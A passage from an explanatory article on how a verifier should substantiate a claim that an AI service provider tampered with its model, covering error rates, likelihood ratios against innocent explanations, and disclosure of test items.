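- **The error rates.** The false-accusation rate needs a confidence interval and the number of honest runs behind it. The power should name the kind of tampering it refers to.
- **The likelihood ratio.** The verifier should report how strongly the evidence favours tampering over each plausible innocent explanation.
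- **Rival explanations.** The verifier should list the bugs, settings, hardware differences and supplier faults it considered, with the test that excluded each one. Any that remain open belong in the accusation too.
- **The raw evidence and the reply.** Others need the prompts, answers and scores to repeat the analysis. The party's answer should appear alongside the accusation.

The running example shows why one likelihood ratio may not be enough. Suppose 100 intervals have an average score of 0.4, and the suspected tampering adds 0.2 to each. The likelihood ratio of tampering to honest work on the calibrated GPU is exp(0.2 × 40 − 0.02 × 100), or about 400. But honest work on the omitted GPU also adds 0.2, so the likelihood ratio of tampering to that explanation is exactly 1. An accusation that reported only the first ratio would be badly misleading, even though the figure is correct.

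### Disclosure and future tests

Full disclosure lets the accused party find mistakes, but it can also help other providers recognise the test. This weakens tests with a fixed set of questions the most. It does much less harm to a test that draws new questions or intervals each time, because the old ones don't reveal the next draw.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues published their evaluation code but plan to share evidence that identifies providers under controlled access only. Moonshot publishes half of its 4,000 test requests and keeps the rest hidden. Vendors can use the public half to find faults, and comparing a vendor's results on the two halves can show whether it has tuned its service to the published requests. If the requests are split at random and a vendor makes about 950 tool calls in each half, 85% of them valid, the share of valid calls would rarely differ between the halves by more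 than four percentage points by chance alone.

The accused party and the adjudicator should see all the evidence, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. The verifier should publish everything except test items it still plans to use. It should replace any items the accusation depends on so that it can publish those too. A verifier who won't show the decisive evidence even to the accused party can still stop buying the service, but shouldn't accuse anyone in public.
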